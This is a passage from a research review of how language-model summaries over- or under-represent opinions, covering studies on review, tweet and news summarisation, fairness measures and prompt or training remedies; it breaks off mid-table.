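- Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed, in all six possible orders. Summaries were slightly closer to the first article by BERTScore, but position explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation. Two other measures, of shared wording and factual support, found no significant effect.
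- *When Bigger Isn't Better* reports minimal effects of position for its 13 models, also on news.
- *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B on lists of 500 and 1,000 public comments. How well a summary represented a comment did not consistently rise or fall with the comment's place in the list.

Strong order effects therefore seem to be mainly a problem with older models. But shuffling the reviews takes almost no effort, and it guards against any remaining effect when a site sorts them by rating.

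### Choosing among several summaries

DeYoung and colleagues also propose a remedy that leaves the model unchanged. It has four steps:

1. The model writes five different summaries. For most models, the researchers used a search method that penalises candidates for resembling one another.
2. A separate classifier labels each input review as positive or negative, and the share of positive reviews becomes the target.
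3. The tone model rates each of the five summaries.
4. The program picks the summary whose rating is closest to the target.

For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, the target was 37% and the five candidates scored 24%, 43%, 29%, 43% and 41%. The program would choose the last one, in which the film "has its moments" but the jokes are crass.

On the original film reviews, this raised PRIMERA's R² from 0.608 to 0.749 and T5 Small's from 0.441 to 0.692. GPT-4's barely rose, from 0.808 to 0.814. When the researchers used the true Tomatometer as the target instead of the classifier's estimate, GPT-4 reached 0.914. It had therefore often written a better-matched summary that the program did not pick.

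These gains come partly from using the same tone model to select and grade the summaries. If the model mistakes sarcasm for praise, the program will select summaries that benefit from the error, and the score will still rise. A blind comparison provides some independent support: two of the researchers judged 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries and preferred the tone of the selected ones significantly more often. The pairs came from the fifth of cases where the two summaries differed most in tone, so the benefit for a typical film is probably smaller. The published gains are also for the original reviews, so they don't show whether selection helps after deletions, when GPT-4's summaries most needed improvement.

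The program can also return no summary if no candidate fits. In a parallel test on summaries of medical trials, it returned none 45% of the time with GPT-4. That may be acceptable in medicine, where a wrong summary can do harm, but a shop would need something else to show its customers.

### Amazon reviews with either side in the majority

Li and colleagues asked 13 language models from 2023 and 2024 to summarize sets of eight Amazon reviews in about 50 words per set. They chose 300 sets so that negative, neutral and positive reviews each dominated equally often. They measured each side's coverage, which is equal in a fair summary.

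All 13 models covered negative reviews more than the average review. Coverage was lowest for positive reviews in 11 models and for neutral reviews in the other two. Li and colleagues therefore warn shoppers that these summaries may give too much weight to complaints.

Some of this lean may come from the reviews themselves, perhaps because complaints contain more of the points that other reviewers mention. Sentences copied at random from the same reviews also favoured negative ones, with a Coverage Parity score of 0.008, where 0 is perfectly fair. The language models scored between 0.008 and 0.022. However, COOP, an older program designed for summarising reviews, favoured positive reviews, with a score of 0.048.

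For six models, Li and colleagues also give separate figures for sets with mostly negative reviews and sets with mostly positive reviews. These figures can be used to separate a side preference from a pull towards the majority, much as the earlier formulas did for tweets. The gap for each kind of set is the coverage of negative reviews minus that of positive reviews. A preference for negative reviews raises both gaps, while a pull towards the majority raises the gap in mostly negative sets and lowers it in mostly positive sets. Half the sum of the gaps is therefore the side preference, and half the difference is the pull towards the majority. The first two columns of figures below are the gaps, subtracted from the published table, and the last two come from this calculation, which Li and colleagues don't make.

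| Model | Gap, mostly negative reviews | Gap, mostly positive reviews | Preference for negative reviews | Pull towards the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.107 | +0.022 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Llama2-70b | +0.057 | −0.061 | −0.002 | 0.059 |
| Llama3.1-70b | +0.118 | −0.016 | 0.051 | 0.067 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | +0.075 | −0.018 | 0.029 | 0.047 |
| Gemma2-27b | +0.118 | −0.009 | 0.055 | 0.064 |
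| Claude 3 Haiku | +0.103 | −0.043 | 0.030 | 0.073 |

All six models shift towards whichever side is in the majority, and in five of them this shift is larger than the side preference. The exception is GPT-3.5, which covered negative reviews better even when most reviews were positive.

Llama2-70b had the best Coverage Parity of the 13 models on Amazon reviews, but the calculation suggests that this is because its errors cancel out. Its summaries favour complaints about unpopular products and praise for popular ones, so they show almost no overall preference for either side across a balanced collection.

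About 80% of Amazon ratings are four or five stars, so the column for mostly positive reviews best describes the typical product. In that column, five of the six models favoured praise. The warning to shoppers about complaints holds for a collection in which each kind of review dominates equally often, but summaries of most products on the site would probably favour praise.

### The same models on tweets and news

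Li and colleagues ran the 13 models on four other collections, each with 300 balanced inputs. Some were about political leaning, and others were about whether a text supported or opposed a target or claim.

| Texts | Most over-represented | Most under-represented |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Negative (13 models) | Positive (11), neutral (2) |
| Tweets on political topics | Left (13) | Centre (13) |
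| Political news articles | Right (10), centre (3) | Left (13) |
| Tweets for or against a target | For (13) | Against (13) |
| News articles for or against a claim | Against (13) | For (13) |

The agreement between the 13 models is striking, but their results aren't independent, because every model summarized the same texts and the same entailment model determined which texts supported each statement. If the left-leaning tweets in this collection are easier to match to a summary, all 13 models will appear to lean left.

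The reversal between tweets and news is also evidence against a fixed political preference, because a model that simply favoured the left would do so in both. The lean on political tweets is tiny, with the models' Coverage Parity scores between 0.003 and 0.007, compared with 0.003 for sentences copied at random. On political news, the scores were between 0.010 and 0.023, compared with 0.005 for random sentences, so that lean is harder to dismiss.

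The last row of the table probably partly reflects how journalists write. One of the claims is that the singer Robert Plant tore up a contract for a Led Zeppelin reunion. A journalist who denies the story first has to retell it, including the number of concerts and the billionaire who was supposed to pay for them. The article therefore supports statements about both the rumour and the denial, while an article that presents the rumour as true supports only statements about the rumour. Articles against a claim can thus get higher coverage even from an even-handed summary.

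Which model was fairest depended on the score. Gemma2-27b did best on Equal Coverage, which measures fairness in individual summaries, and Llama2-70b did best on Coverage Parity, which measures it across the whole collection. Claude 3 Sonnet did well on both, and Li and colleagues name it as the fairest overall.

### Tone in newer review studies

A summary can mention every complaint and still make a product sound better than its reviews do. For example, a hotel summary might turn "I didn't sleep for three nights" into "Some guests noticed street noise", which reports the complaint much more mildly. Researchers who measure tone can therefore find a lean that they would miss if they checked only which complaints were mentioned.

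Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews one at a time. GPT-4o-mini then classified the tone of each review and its summary. GPT-3.5 turned a positive review into a neutral summary in 7.4% of all its summaries, and a negative review into a neutral one in 3.9%. Two Llama models had similar results. For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the figures were 21.2% and 6.9%. Changes from positive to negative and from negative to positive each made up at most about 2% of summaries.

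The models that Alessa and colleagues tested may have softened a much larger share of complaints than of praise, although the researchers conclude that models tend to play down praise. Their percentages are shares of all summaries, and most Amazon reviews are positive, so there were more positive reviews to soften. If their sample was 80% positive and 12% negative, like Amazon's ratings in general, GPT-3.5 neutralised about 9% of the positive reviews and a third of the negative ones. Each input was a single review, so this softening can't come from merging opposing opinions.

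*Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, similarly reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews raised their sentiment by up to 0.4 for bad hotels and by 0.2 for good ones. This combines a preference for praise with flattening, since both groups sound better and the difference between them shrinks.

The newest film study covers more capable models. Aghaebe and colleagues had five models summarize critics' reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10. One score, for prevalence, measured how well a summary reflected how common each opinion was, and another measured how clearly it showed disagreements. When the models had to combine the reviews themselves, GPT-5 scored 6.8 for prevalence, and two Qwen3 models scored about the same. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.5 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.3, partly because they often wrote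 incomplete or unusable text.

The researchers then had a program, instead of the language models, weigh the opinions. The program recorded whether each critic liked or disliked seven aspects of the film, such as its plot and pacing, and looked for the combination of verdicts that disagreed least with the critics as a group. The language model only put the result into words. This raised the prevalence scores of the two Llama models to 7.0 and 6.6, but it lowered GPT-5's prevalence score from 6.8 to 6.2 and its score for the clarity of disagreements from 6.7 to 5.1.

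GPT-5's loss may result from the method. If 15 critics like a plot and five dislike it, calling it good contradicts five people and calling it bad contradicts 15. A program that only counts these contradictions will always choose the majority's verdict, and the model that writes the summary may receive no sign that anyone disagreed. Aghaebe and colleagues didn't vary the mix of reviews, so we can't tell from their scores whether GPT-5 flattens opinion or exaggerates it.

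### Flattening and the pull towards the majority

The film and Amazon studies seem to contradict each other partly because "flatten" has two meanings. Aghaebe and colleagues write that small models flatten disagreement, meaning that dissent disappears and the majority view takes over. This report calls that exaggeration and uses "flattening" for the opposite, when the tone of the summaries changes less than the reviews do. DeYoung and colleagues found flattening in this second sense.

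Differences between the models don't seem to be the main explanation, since similar models gave opposite results, though on different texts. GPT-3.5's summaries leaned towards the majority in the Amazon study, but its summaries of election tweets in *REFER* hardly changed with the mix of input tweets, at least according to the classifier.

The conflict can arise from the fairness standards alone. Suppose six of eight reviews are on one side and two on the other, and the researchers then swap the majority. The table shows two models that favour the majority equally by Li and colleagues' measure.

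| How much the reviews repeat each other | Majority's share of the summary | Coverage of majority and minority | Pull towards the majority | Response to the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a side's reviewers make each of its points | 60% | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Every reviewer makes different points | 90% | 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.6 |

In the first row, the majority wrote 75% of the reviews but gets 60% of the summary, which is flattening by the proportional standard. But each review supports half of its own side's statements, so coverage is 0.5 × 60%, or 0.30, for a majority review and 0.5 × 40%, or 0.20, for a minority review. By the coverage standard, the majority therefore gets too much room. In the second row, the model exaggerates by both standards. Unless we know how much the reviews repeat each other, we can't tell which kind of model produced a pull of 0.04 to 0.07.

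The strength of the majority could also matter. Suppose a model always writes three statements for the larger side and one for the smaller side, in the manner of Amazon's "However, some" summaries:

| Minority's share of the reviews | Minority's share of the summary | Response when the sides swap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 25% | 25% | 1 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.6 |

The same habit exaggerates a narrow majority, matches a 75% majority and flattens a large one. The board game summary that The Star described, which gave a lot of space to a rare complaint, fits the bottom of this table. A model with this habit would also look like a flattener in a test like DeYoung and colleagues'. If the mixes run evenly from all negative to all positive, the best-fit straight line through its summaries has a slope of about 0.75. Such a habit would also produce the jumps between low and high ratings that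 DeYoung and colleagues saw in their plots.

Order effects can also hide exaggeration, because a model that writes a warm summary for one ordering of the reviews and a harsh one for another looks balanced on average. Tone varied with order for most of the older systems, so this probably explains some of their flattening. The explanation is less convincing for recent models, which react less to order.

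The difference in standards is the most certain of these explanations, because it follows from the formulas and needs no assumption about how models behave. It also limits what the Amazon study can prove, because a pull towards the majority in coverage doesn't show that the majority got more than its proportional share.

Li and colleagues scored the same kind of summaries by a proportional measure. On Amazon reviews, the average distance between the summary's mix and the input's ranged from 0.195 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.255 for Llama2-13b. They published these distances without a direction, so we can't tell whether the majority got too much space or too little. The measure also relies on BARTScore, so people would need to count statements to check even signed figures.

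## Giving many models the same input

The experiments so far changed the input and compared the summaries. Researchers can also keep the input fixed and change the model. Suppose three models summarise the same few hundred sets of ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning tweets, and give the left an average of 45%, 60% and 70% of the space. The tweets can't explain the 25-point spread, because all three models read the same ones. Since every set is evenly split, a consistent lean can't come from one side having more tweets, but it could still come from another difference between the tweets, such as one side writing clearer sentences.

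This design can't reveal a bias that all the models share. If all three gave the left 60%, they would look equally good. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* provides an example of a shared bias. On ten topics, with 300 public comments each, every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well than the rest, by 0.031 to 0.040 on the study's scale. The models differed by less than 0.01, so ranking them would have missed most of this bias. The researchers noticed it because they also calculated the gap for randomly chosen comments, which was about 0.001.

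If the inputs are all balanced, the design also misses any effect of skew, so some comparisons include uneven inputs.

### Nine models and six kinds of text

Zhang and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023. They tested nine models, all now several generations old, on their benchmark PerspectiveSumm, a fixed collection of tweets about the drug Claritin, tweets about the 2016 election, Yelp and Amazon reviews, US Supreme Court hearings and public debates. The table gives the BUR, the share of summaries that under-represent some group, for the tweets and reviews. Each figure is an average over the three matching methods described earlier.

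| Texts | Groups | GPT-4 | Range across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin tweets | 2 (men and women) | 66% | 62–68% |
| Election tweets | 3 (two sides and neutral) | 80% | 79–87% |
| Yelp reviews | 3 (positive, neutral, negative) | 39% | 36–46% |
| Amazon reviews | 5 (star ratings) | 75% | 74–84% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most models do badly. The models differ by at most 11 points on any one kind of text, while GPT-4's rate varies by 40 points between Yelp reviews and election tweets. The benchmark therefore shows more about the texts and the scoring than about which model to choose.

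The Amazon figure is the clearest case. Suppose that four of eight equally long reviews give five stars, two give four stars, one gives three and one gives one. To count as fair, a summary has to give each rating at least 80% of its share of the input, so the ratings need at least 40%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the summary. Suppose also that each statement in the summary comes from a single rating. A summary with four statements can't be fair, because it would need five, with two for the five-star reviews and one for each of the other ratings. A summary with eight statements is fair only if it splits them exactly 4, 2, 1 and 1.

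The matching methods add to the problem, because four-star and five-star reviewers often write much the same things. A method that always divided a summary evenly among the five ratings would judge the summary unfair for every product where at least three of the eight reviews gave the same rating. BARTScore comes close to this pattern. It rated between 91.6% and 93.6% of each model's Amazon summaries unfair, while simple word matching rated 60% of GPT-4's unfair.

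The ninth model, Claude Instant, could read whole court hearings and debates, which the others received in pieces. Its summaries were unfair for 99% of the hearings and all of the debates, because with many speakers at least one nearly always gets too little space. The average shortfall per speaker was only about two percentage points.

### Human summaries and human judges

Zhang and colleagues also scored about 100 summaries written by people and found them less fair than GPT-3.5's summaries. One human summary ignored a product's negative reviews, and another focused on the negative reviews and ignored the four-star and five-star ones. If this finding is right, training a model to imitate human summaries won't make it fair.

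| BUR by matching method | Words | BERTScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, people | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Amazon, GPT-3.5 | 68% | 77% | 93% |
| Yelp, people | 68% | 53% | 56% |
| Yelp, GPT-3.5 | 21% | 36% | 64% |

Two problems weaken the comparison. By BARTScore, the method that Zhang and colleagues checked most closely against human labels, human summaries had slightly lower unfair rates than GPT-3.5's. The scores for human summaries of Amazon reviews also look wrong, because two very different methods gave the same BUR of 95% and the same UER, or average shortfall, of 18.5%. With five ratings, the UER can't exceed 20%, because the shortfalls add up to at most 100 points and the formula divides that total by five. A UER of 18.5% would mean that hardly any of the text in the human summaries went to the ratings that should have received it.

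*Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a later comparison with human writing, looked at slant in wording. It tested news summaries from 27 systems and found that several large models framed the news more often than the human-written summaries did. Neither this result nor the earlier one shows that people or models are fairer in general, because the earlier study counts whose opinions appear and this one looks at how the summary presents them.

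Human judges did not settle which model was fairest either. On the Claritin tweets, as described earlier, GPT-3.5 looked much worse when annotators counted each group's facts than when they gave an overall rating. On Yelp reviews the difference ran the other way for every model:

| Yelp summaries judged unfair | By counted facts | By overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 45% | 88% |
| GPT-3, a late version | 15% | 65% |
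| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 40% | 88% |

The older GPT-3 model does better on the count, but GPT-3.5 has a slightly better overall rating. Raters may have given more weight to facts that mattered to a diner, which a plain count doesn't reflect. The samples are tiny, though. The 15% and 42% figures represent 3 of 20 summaries and 8 of 19.

### Temperature, length and a stated target

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make GPT-3.5 fairer without retraining it, first by raising its temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. On the Claritin tweets, both the BUR and the UER fell as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, but annotators' ratings of coherence also fell, from 4.3 to 3.7 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by matching words, and a model at a high temperature uses more words that appear in none of the tweets. Part of the improvement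 could therefore come from a change in which words were left to match.

They also asked for summaries of one, three and five sentences. The three-sentence summaries were the fairest and the one-sentence summaries were the least fair, which fits the earlier point that very short summaries can't be proportional. Annotators rated the five-sentence summaries much less readable than the three-sentence ones (2.9 versus 4.6).

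The third method was a longer prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe it as adding a definition of fairness, but it also gives the model the proportions to reproduce in its summary. For the Claritin tweets, these are the percentages written by men and by women. Someone has to label the texts before anyone can use such a prompt.

| BUR, by matching words | Plain prompt | With the shares stated |
|---|---|---|
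| GPT-3.5, election tweets | 72.67% | 67.04% |
| GPT-3.5, Claritin tweets | 51.11% | 47.48% |
| GPT-3.5, Yelp reviews | 21.80% | 21.73% |
| Llama 2 13B, election tweets | 60.07% | 68.44% |
| Llama 2 13B, Claritin tweets | 47.04% | 45.26% |
| Llama 2 13B, Yelp reviews | 21.80% | 23.13% |

Telling GPT-3.5 the correct proportions reduced its unfair summaries of the election tweets only slightly, from 981 out of 1,350 to 905. The remaining shortfall also fell less evenly on the groups, with the SOF rising from 0.54 to 1.03. Llama 2 got worse on the same tweets, going from 811 unfair summaries to 924. Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes repeated the question or commented on how fair the summary would be, which takes up space without representing any group.

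### Balanced news from the left, centre and right

*When Bigger Isn't Better*, from April 2026, applies the fixed-input design to thirteen open models in three families. The researchers grouped 742 American news articles into 181 events, each covered by at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning outlet. A classifier then labelled the content of the summaries.

The first three columns of figures below come from the balanced test described earlier, where each share should be about 33%. The last two, the gap and the distance, cover all the events, and lower is better for both. The gap is the difference between the largest and smallest of a summary's three shares. The distance is how far the summary's political mix is from the input's.

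| Model | Left | Centre | Right | Gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% | 0.538 | 0.425 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 30.3% | 7.2% | 62.5% | 0.586 | 0.409 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26.8% | 18.0% | 55.3% | 0.481 | 0.540 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% | 0.578 | 0.517 |
| Llama-3 1B | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% | 0.569 | 0.509 |
| Llama-3 3B | 37.4% | 6.2% | 56.4% | 0.602 | 0.438 |
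| Llama-3 8B | 39.2% | 6.8% | 54.0% | 0.590 | 0.413 |
| Llama-3 70B | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% | 0.613 | 0.420 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% | 0.570 | 0.481 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.3% | 4.1% | 47.5% | 0.585 | 0.423 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0% | 8.2% | 47.8% | 0.553 | 0.470 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.6% | 5.5% | 48.9% | 0.578 | 0.412 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% | 0.496 | 0.589 |

Every model gave the centre too little space, between 4% and 22%. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the models' training text or the task of summarising. Another possible cause is the classifier, because the same one labelled the summaries from all thirteen models. It was trained on articles, and "centre" in the input means that a centrist outlet published the article, not that each sentence is neutral. If the classifier seldom labels short passages as centrist, every model will appear to underrepresent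 the centre. Running it on sentences from the original articles would show whether it does.

Other studies of news have found different results. Kennedy and colleagues found a drift towards the centre. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2025) examined summaries of 20,344 articles on five contested issues and found that several well-known models leaned towards the Democrats, most strongly on gun control and healthcare, whereas most of the thirteen models in the table lean right. The studies used different articles, models and measures, so neither lean can be assumed to hold for language models in general.

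In the last two columns of the table, the model with the smallest gap has the largest distance in all three families. The researchers call this a trade-off between equal and proportional fairness, but it more likely comes from how they measured the two. They calculated the gap by labelling each sentence, and the distance from the classifier's confidence about the summary as a whole. Equal and proportional fairness require the same summary when the input is balanced, and 75 of the 181 events had exactly one article from each side. Another 57 had four articles, so they were only slightly uneven.

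The researchers also tested five remedies. Four were prompts:

- An instruction to separate fact from opinion and represent the different perspectives.
- A persona, which told the model that it was an unbiased assistant.
- A list of steps for finding and reporting each side's view.
- A prompt that named each article's publisher and its political leaning and asked for proportional treatment.

The list of steps gave the most consistent improvement, while the effects of the other prompts depended on the model. None of the prompts did much to preserve the articles' tone towards the people they mentioned. In all three families, the summaries also kept a smaller share of the named people and organisations when the prompts were used, so a reader might get a more balanced account that leaves out more of the participants.

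The fourth prompt seems to have reduced summary quality the most, but the published quality scores need checking. For seven of the Llama and Qwen models, ROUGE-1 is exactly 0.038 lower than with the plain prompt in each of four article orders. Separate runs of different models would almost never produce identical drops.

For the fifth remedy, the largest model in each family compared the summaries written by all the family's models and picked the fairest. This improved the gap for Llama, changed little for Qwen and made Gemma worse on every measure except the distance. A judge from the same family may share the lean it is supposed to detect, so a judge from another family would be a better test.

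### Whether larger models are fairer

Larger models in the table did not consistently do better. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap than its 27-billion-parameter one, and the smallest Llama model had the smallest gap in its family. Qwen's largest model had the smallest gap in its family but the largest distance. The direction of the lean sometimes changed with size. The smallest Qwen model was at 54% left and the largest at 51% right.

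The researchers recommend medium-sized models, partly because those had the best combined results on charts of five measures. That advice depends on how much each measure should count, and two of the five rank the top models in opposite order. Size was the most important factor in their statistical test, but only two sizes, 1 and 3 billion parameters, occur in more than one model family, so the test can hardly separate the effect of size from other differences between individual models.

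Older results also show that size alone doesn't help much. In PerspectiveSumm, the BUR on election tweets was 78.6%, 79.3% and 79.8% for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On Yelp reviews, the 13-billion model did best, the 70-billion model was slightly behind, and the 7-billion model did worst. GPT-4 was not clearly fairer than GPT-3.5. On Claritin tweets, GPT-3.5 did better with ten evenly split tweets, while GPT-4 did better on most of the uneven sets.

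A model's size may matter more for how well it follows instructions. Huang and colleagues report in *REFER* that their prompts improved fairness most in larger models. Very small models can also fail simply because they write unusable summaries, as the Llama models did in the film study by Aghaebe and colleagues. None of these size comparisons covers the largest models of late 2026.

### Writing news articles from given opinions

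A model's lean might appear more clearly in a task that allows more freedom than summarising. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, had seven models write 10,850 news articles on 31 political topics. For each article, the model received ten short statements from invented people. One, three, five, seven or nine of the statements leaned left, so each side was in the minority equally often.

GPT-4o then scored each article. A left-leaning headline or conclusion counted −2 and a right-leaning one +2. A faithful quotation counted −1 or +1, depending on the speaker's side. A quotation that reversed the speaker's view counted −3 or +3. An article with a negative total was classed as left-leaning and one with a positive total as right-leaning. Only a total of zero was classed as neutral.

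Yoo and Shin measured whether a model favoured one side by taking the chance of a left-leaning article when the left was the minority and subtracting the chance of a right-leaning article when the right was the minority. A model that followed the majority, whichever side it was, would score zero.

| Model | Advantage of a left minority |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | +25 points |
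| GPT-3.5 | +16 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +3 |
| GPT-4o | −1 |

Yoo and Shin call this pattern "selective compliance" because the models gave extra weight to the view they preferred when it was in the minority and otherwise followed the majority. The evidence is clear for the first three models and borderline for Mixtral. For GPT-4o and the two Qwen models, the difference from zero could be due to chance.

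Even when the statements were evenly split, only 11% of the articles were neutral on average. The scoring makes that figure too low. Headlines and conclusions always contribute an even number of points and each person quoted contributes an odd number, so an article that quotes three people can't total zero, however balanced it is. Yoo and Shin's instructions also discouraged neutrality by telling the models to act as reporters with a personal stance and allowing them to leave out statements to support it.

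These models were allowed to omit material, which is the main difference from summarising. A summariser's job is to represent what it was given, and an omission that misleads the reader is a failure. The experiment shows which way a model leans when it can choose what to leave out, but not how far it would lean if asked for a faithful summary.

Yoo and Shin told the models to quote people accurately, a rule that also applies to summaries, but GPT-4o scored 33% to 38% of the quotations as reversing the speaker's view. In the DeepSeek model's articles, two-thirds of these reversals presented a right-leaning speaker as left-leaning, while those in GPT-4o's own articles were split almost evenly between the two directions. Two people checked GPT-4o's scoring and agreed with it almost perfectly, but they checked only 150 immigration articles by one Qwen model.

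### The newest models

Yoo and Shin's results also show that a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to its summaries. When they made GPT-4o choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement, it chose the left-leaning one 98% of the time. When it wrote articles from other people's statements, 49% of the articles leaned left and 47% leaned right.

The same caution applies to recent tests of stated opinions. *Whose Side Are You On?* (November 2026) examined the stances models take on politicians' social media posts. Most models favoured posts by Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans. The models tested include GPT-5.6, but they had to react to the posts, not summarise them.

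*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gave six current models the same 107 political issues in neutral wording and asked them to write about each one. GPT's text was usually balanced on 77 issues and supportive on two, while Grok's was usually supportive on 50 and balanced on nine. The input was the same, so it can't explain the difference. "Supportive" means agreeing with a proposal, whichever side it comes from, so the result shows that some models agree with proposals more often, not that they lean left or right.

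*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, from July 2026, is the closest recent test of actual summaries. The browsers' summaries were less partisan than the articles across outlets and topics, although the browsers differed in how much they reduced the partisanship. They toned down articles favourable to Republicans more strongly, and Microsoft's Edge did so most of all.

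Such a difference can create a lean even if every summary is more neutral than its source. Suppose half the articles favour the Democrats by 10 points on some scale and half favour the Republicans by 10. If a browser reduces the first group to 6 points and the second to 3, the average moves from zero to 1.5 points in favour of the Democrats.

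## Changing the prompt, the training or the weights

Attempts to repair one-sided summaries also test what causes them. If engineers change the prompt or the model but keep the same reviews, the reviews can't explain any change in the summary's mix of opinions. The size of the change shows how much of the original mix was avoidable. Retraining produced large changes of this kind in the tweet experiments. Adapters raised BART Base's response from 0.30 to 0.80, and full fine-tuning gave the same model a strong lean to the left.

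### Asking the model to count first

Changing the prompt takes the least work, and anyone who uses a model can do it. Huang and colleagues based their *REFER* prompt on work by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others, who found that people reason more accurately about counts ("how many out of 100?") than about probabilities. They instruct the model to determine how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, then to "generate a balanced summary that accurately reflects the frequency of these opinions".

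They added this instruction to five existing prompts: a plain request, "be fair with your output", "You are an unbiased person", "Let's think step by step", and a team of four agents that summarise, count, check and edit. Each of the five models summarised the 900 sets of tweets and 900 sets of reviews with and without the instruction.

The caption of the main results table labels a plus sign as an improvement, but lower scores are fairer on all four measures, and the appendix shows that a minus sign means fairer summaries. For GPT-3.5 with the step-by-step prompt on reviews, the main table gives a change in SPD of −4.07 points, and the appendix lists lower errors for all three input mixes and marks them as better. Some changes also differ in size between the two sets of tables, so the figures below come from the appendix. The results for the team of agents are unreliable because even the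 direction of the change differs between the tables. GPT-3.5's error on reviews rises by 0.8 points in the main table and falls by about 7 in the appendix.

The table gives the average size of the SPD error on reviews for the step-by-step prompt, without and then with the counting instruction.

| Model | Mostly positive | Balanced | Mostly negative | Response to the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.24 → 0.24 |
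| GPT-4o-mini | 0.13 → 0.10 | 0.29 → 0.27 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.36 → 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.32 → 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.46 | 0.42 → 0.32 |

The last column is calculated from these errors using the earlier formulas for tweets. By the same reasoning as for the tweets, the errors on mostly negative reviews must be largely towards praise. The calculation assumes that the other errors are too, which fits the balanced results to within 0.03.

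The instruction to count made all three GPT models somewhat fairer and the two Llama models mostly less fair. If counting had worked as intended, the summaries would have followed the mix more closely and the response would have risen towards 1. It barely rose in GPT-4o, stayed the same in GPT-3.5 and fell in the other three models. On tweets, the same calculation gives a response of 0.14 or less for every model, with or without counting. The GPT models improved on reviews because their lean towards praise shrank by two or three points.

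The counting sentence may have produced that improvement by itself. In one published example, Llama 3.1 70B begins its summary with "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative". When GPT-4o-mini splits the summary into single opinions for scoring, this sentence probably becomes one positive and one negative statement, whatever the two numbers are. A summary with four favourable statements and no complaints would then go from 100% to 83% positive without mentioning any faults. Readers may still find this sentence the most useful in the summary, because it states the proportions directly, provided the model counted correctly. Huang and colleagues don't report how often it did, and a correct count doesn't raise any of their four scores.

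Llama 3.1 8B skipped the count in the same example and wrote that the product "has mixed reviews". Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that small models follow complex instructions poorly. The wording of the instruction may also have contributed, because for an input that is 75% positive, "balanced" suggests an even split, while reflecting the frequency requires a three-to-one split.

The effects on the BARTScore measures were small and depended oddly on the rest of the prompt. The counting instruction alone made SOF slightly worse in all five models on mostly positive reviews. When "Let's think step by step" came before it, SOF improved by 6% to 9% in four of them, roughly from 0.12 to 0.11. Excluding the agents, the average shortfall (UER) fell by at most about half a percentage point on either kind of text. On tweets, as explained earlier, these scores barely change whatever the model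 writes, so they probably wouldn't reflect a real improvement either.

Huang and colleagues also tested a prompt that states the true counts, as an upper limit on what counting could achieve. It was the fairest prompt by both SPD and SOF, so accurate counts improved fairness more than the models' own counts did. But it works only if someone has labelled the reviews, as does a similar prompt from Zhang and colleagues, which had mixed results.

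### Rewarding a summary for matching its input

Training can build the goal into the model, so that users don't have to ask for it. Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, rewarded a model when the tone of its summary matched the tone of its input. They started with Flan-T5-large, an open model from Google, and trained it to imitate summaries written by people. Then they had it write its own summaries and scored each one:

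reward = α × tone match + β × content match + γ × fluency

The tone match is the negative of the distance between the summary's polarity and the input's. For reviews, a classifier estimates the probability that each sentence is positive, and polarity is the average of these probabilities. If the reviews average 0.77 and the summary 0.95, the tone match is −0.18. Two other models estimate how similar the summary is to the input in meaning and whether the summary is grammatical. The coefficients α, β and γ set how much each part counts. The policy gradient method then adjusts the summarization model so that wording from summaries with high rewards becomes more likely.

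They tested the method on Amazon reviews of 200 products, with up to 100 reviews per product, and on sets of three political news articles about the same event. The distance in the table is the average gap in polarity between input and summary. ROUGE-1 again measures word overlap with a human-written summary.

| Summaries by | Reviews: distance | Reviews: ROUGE-1 | News: distance | News: ROUGE-1 |
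|---|---|---|---|---|
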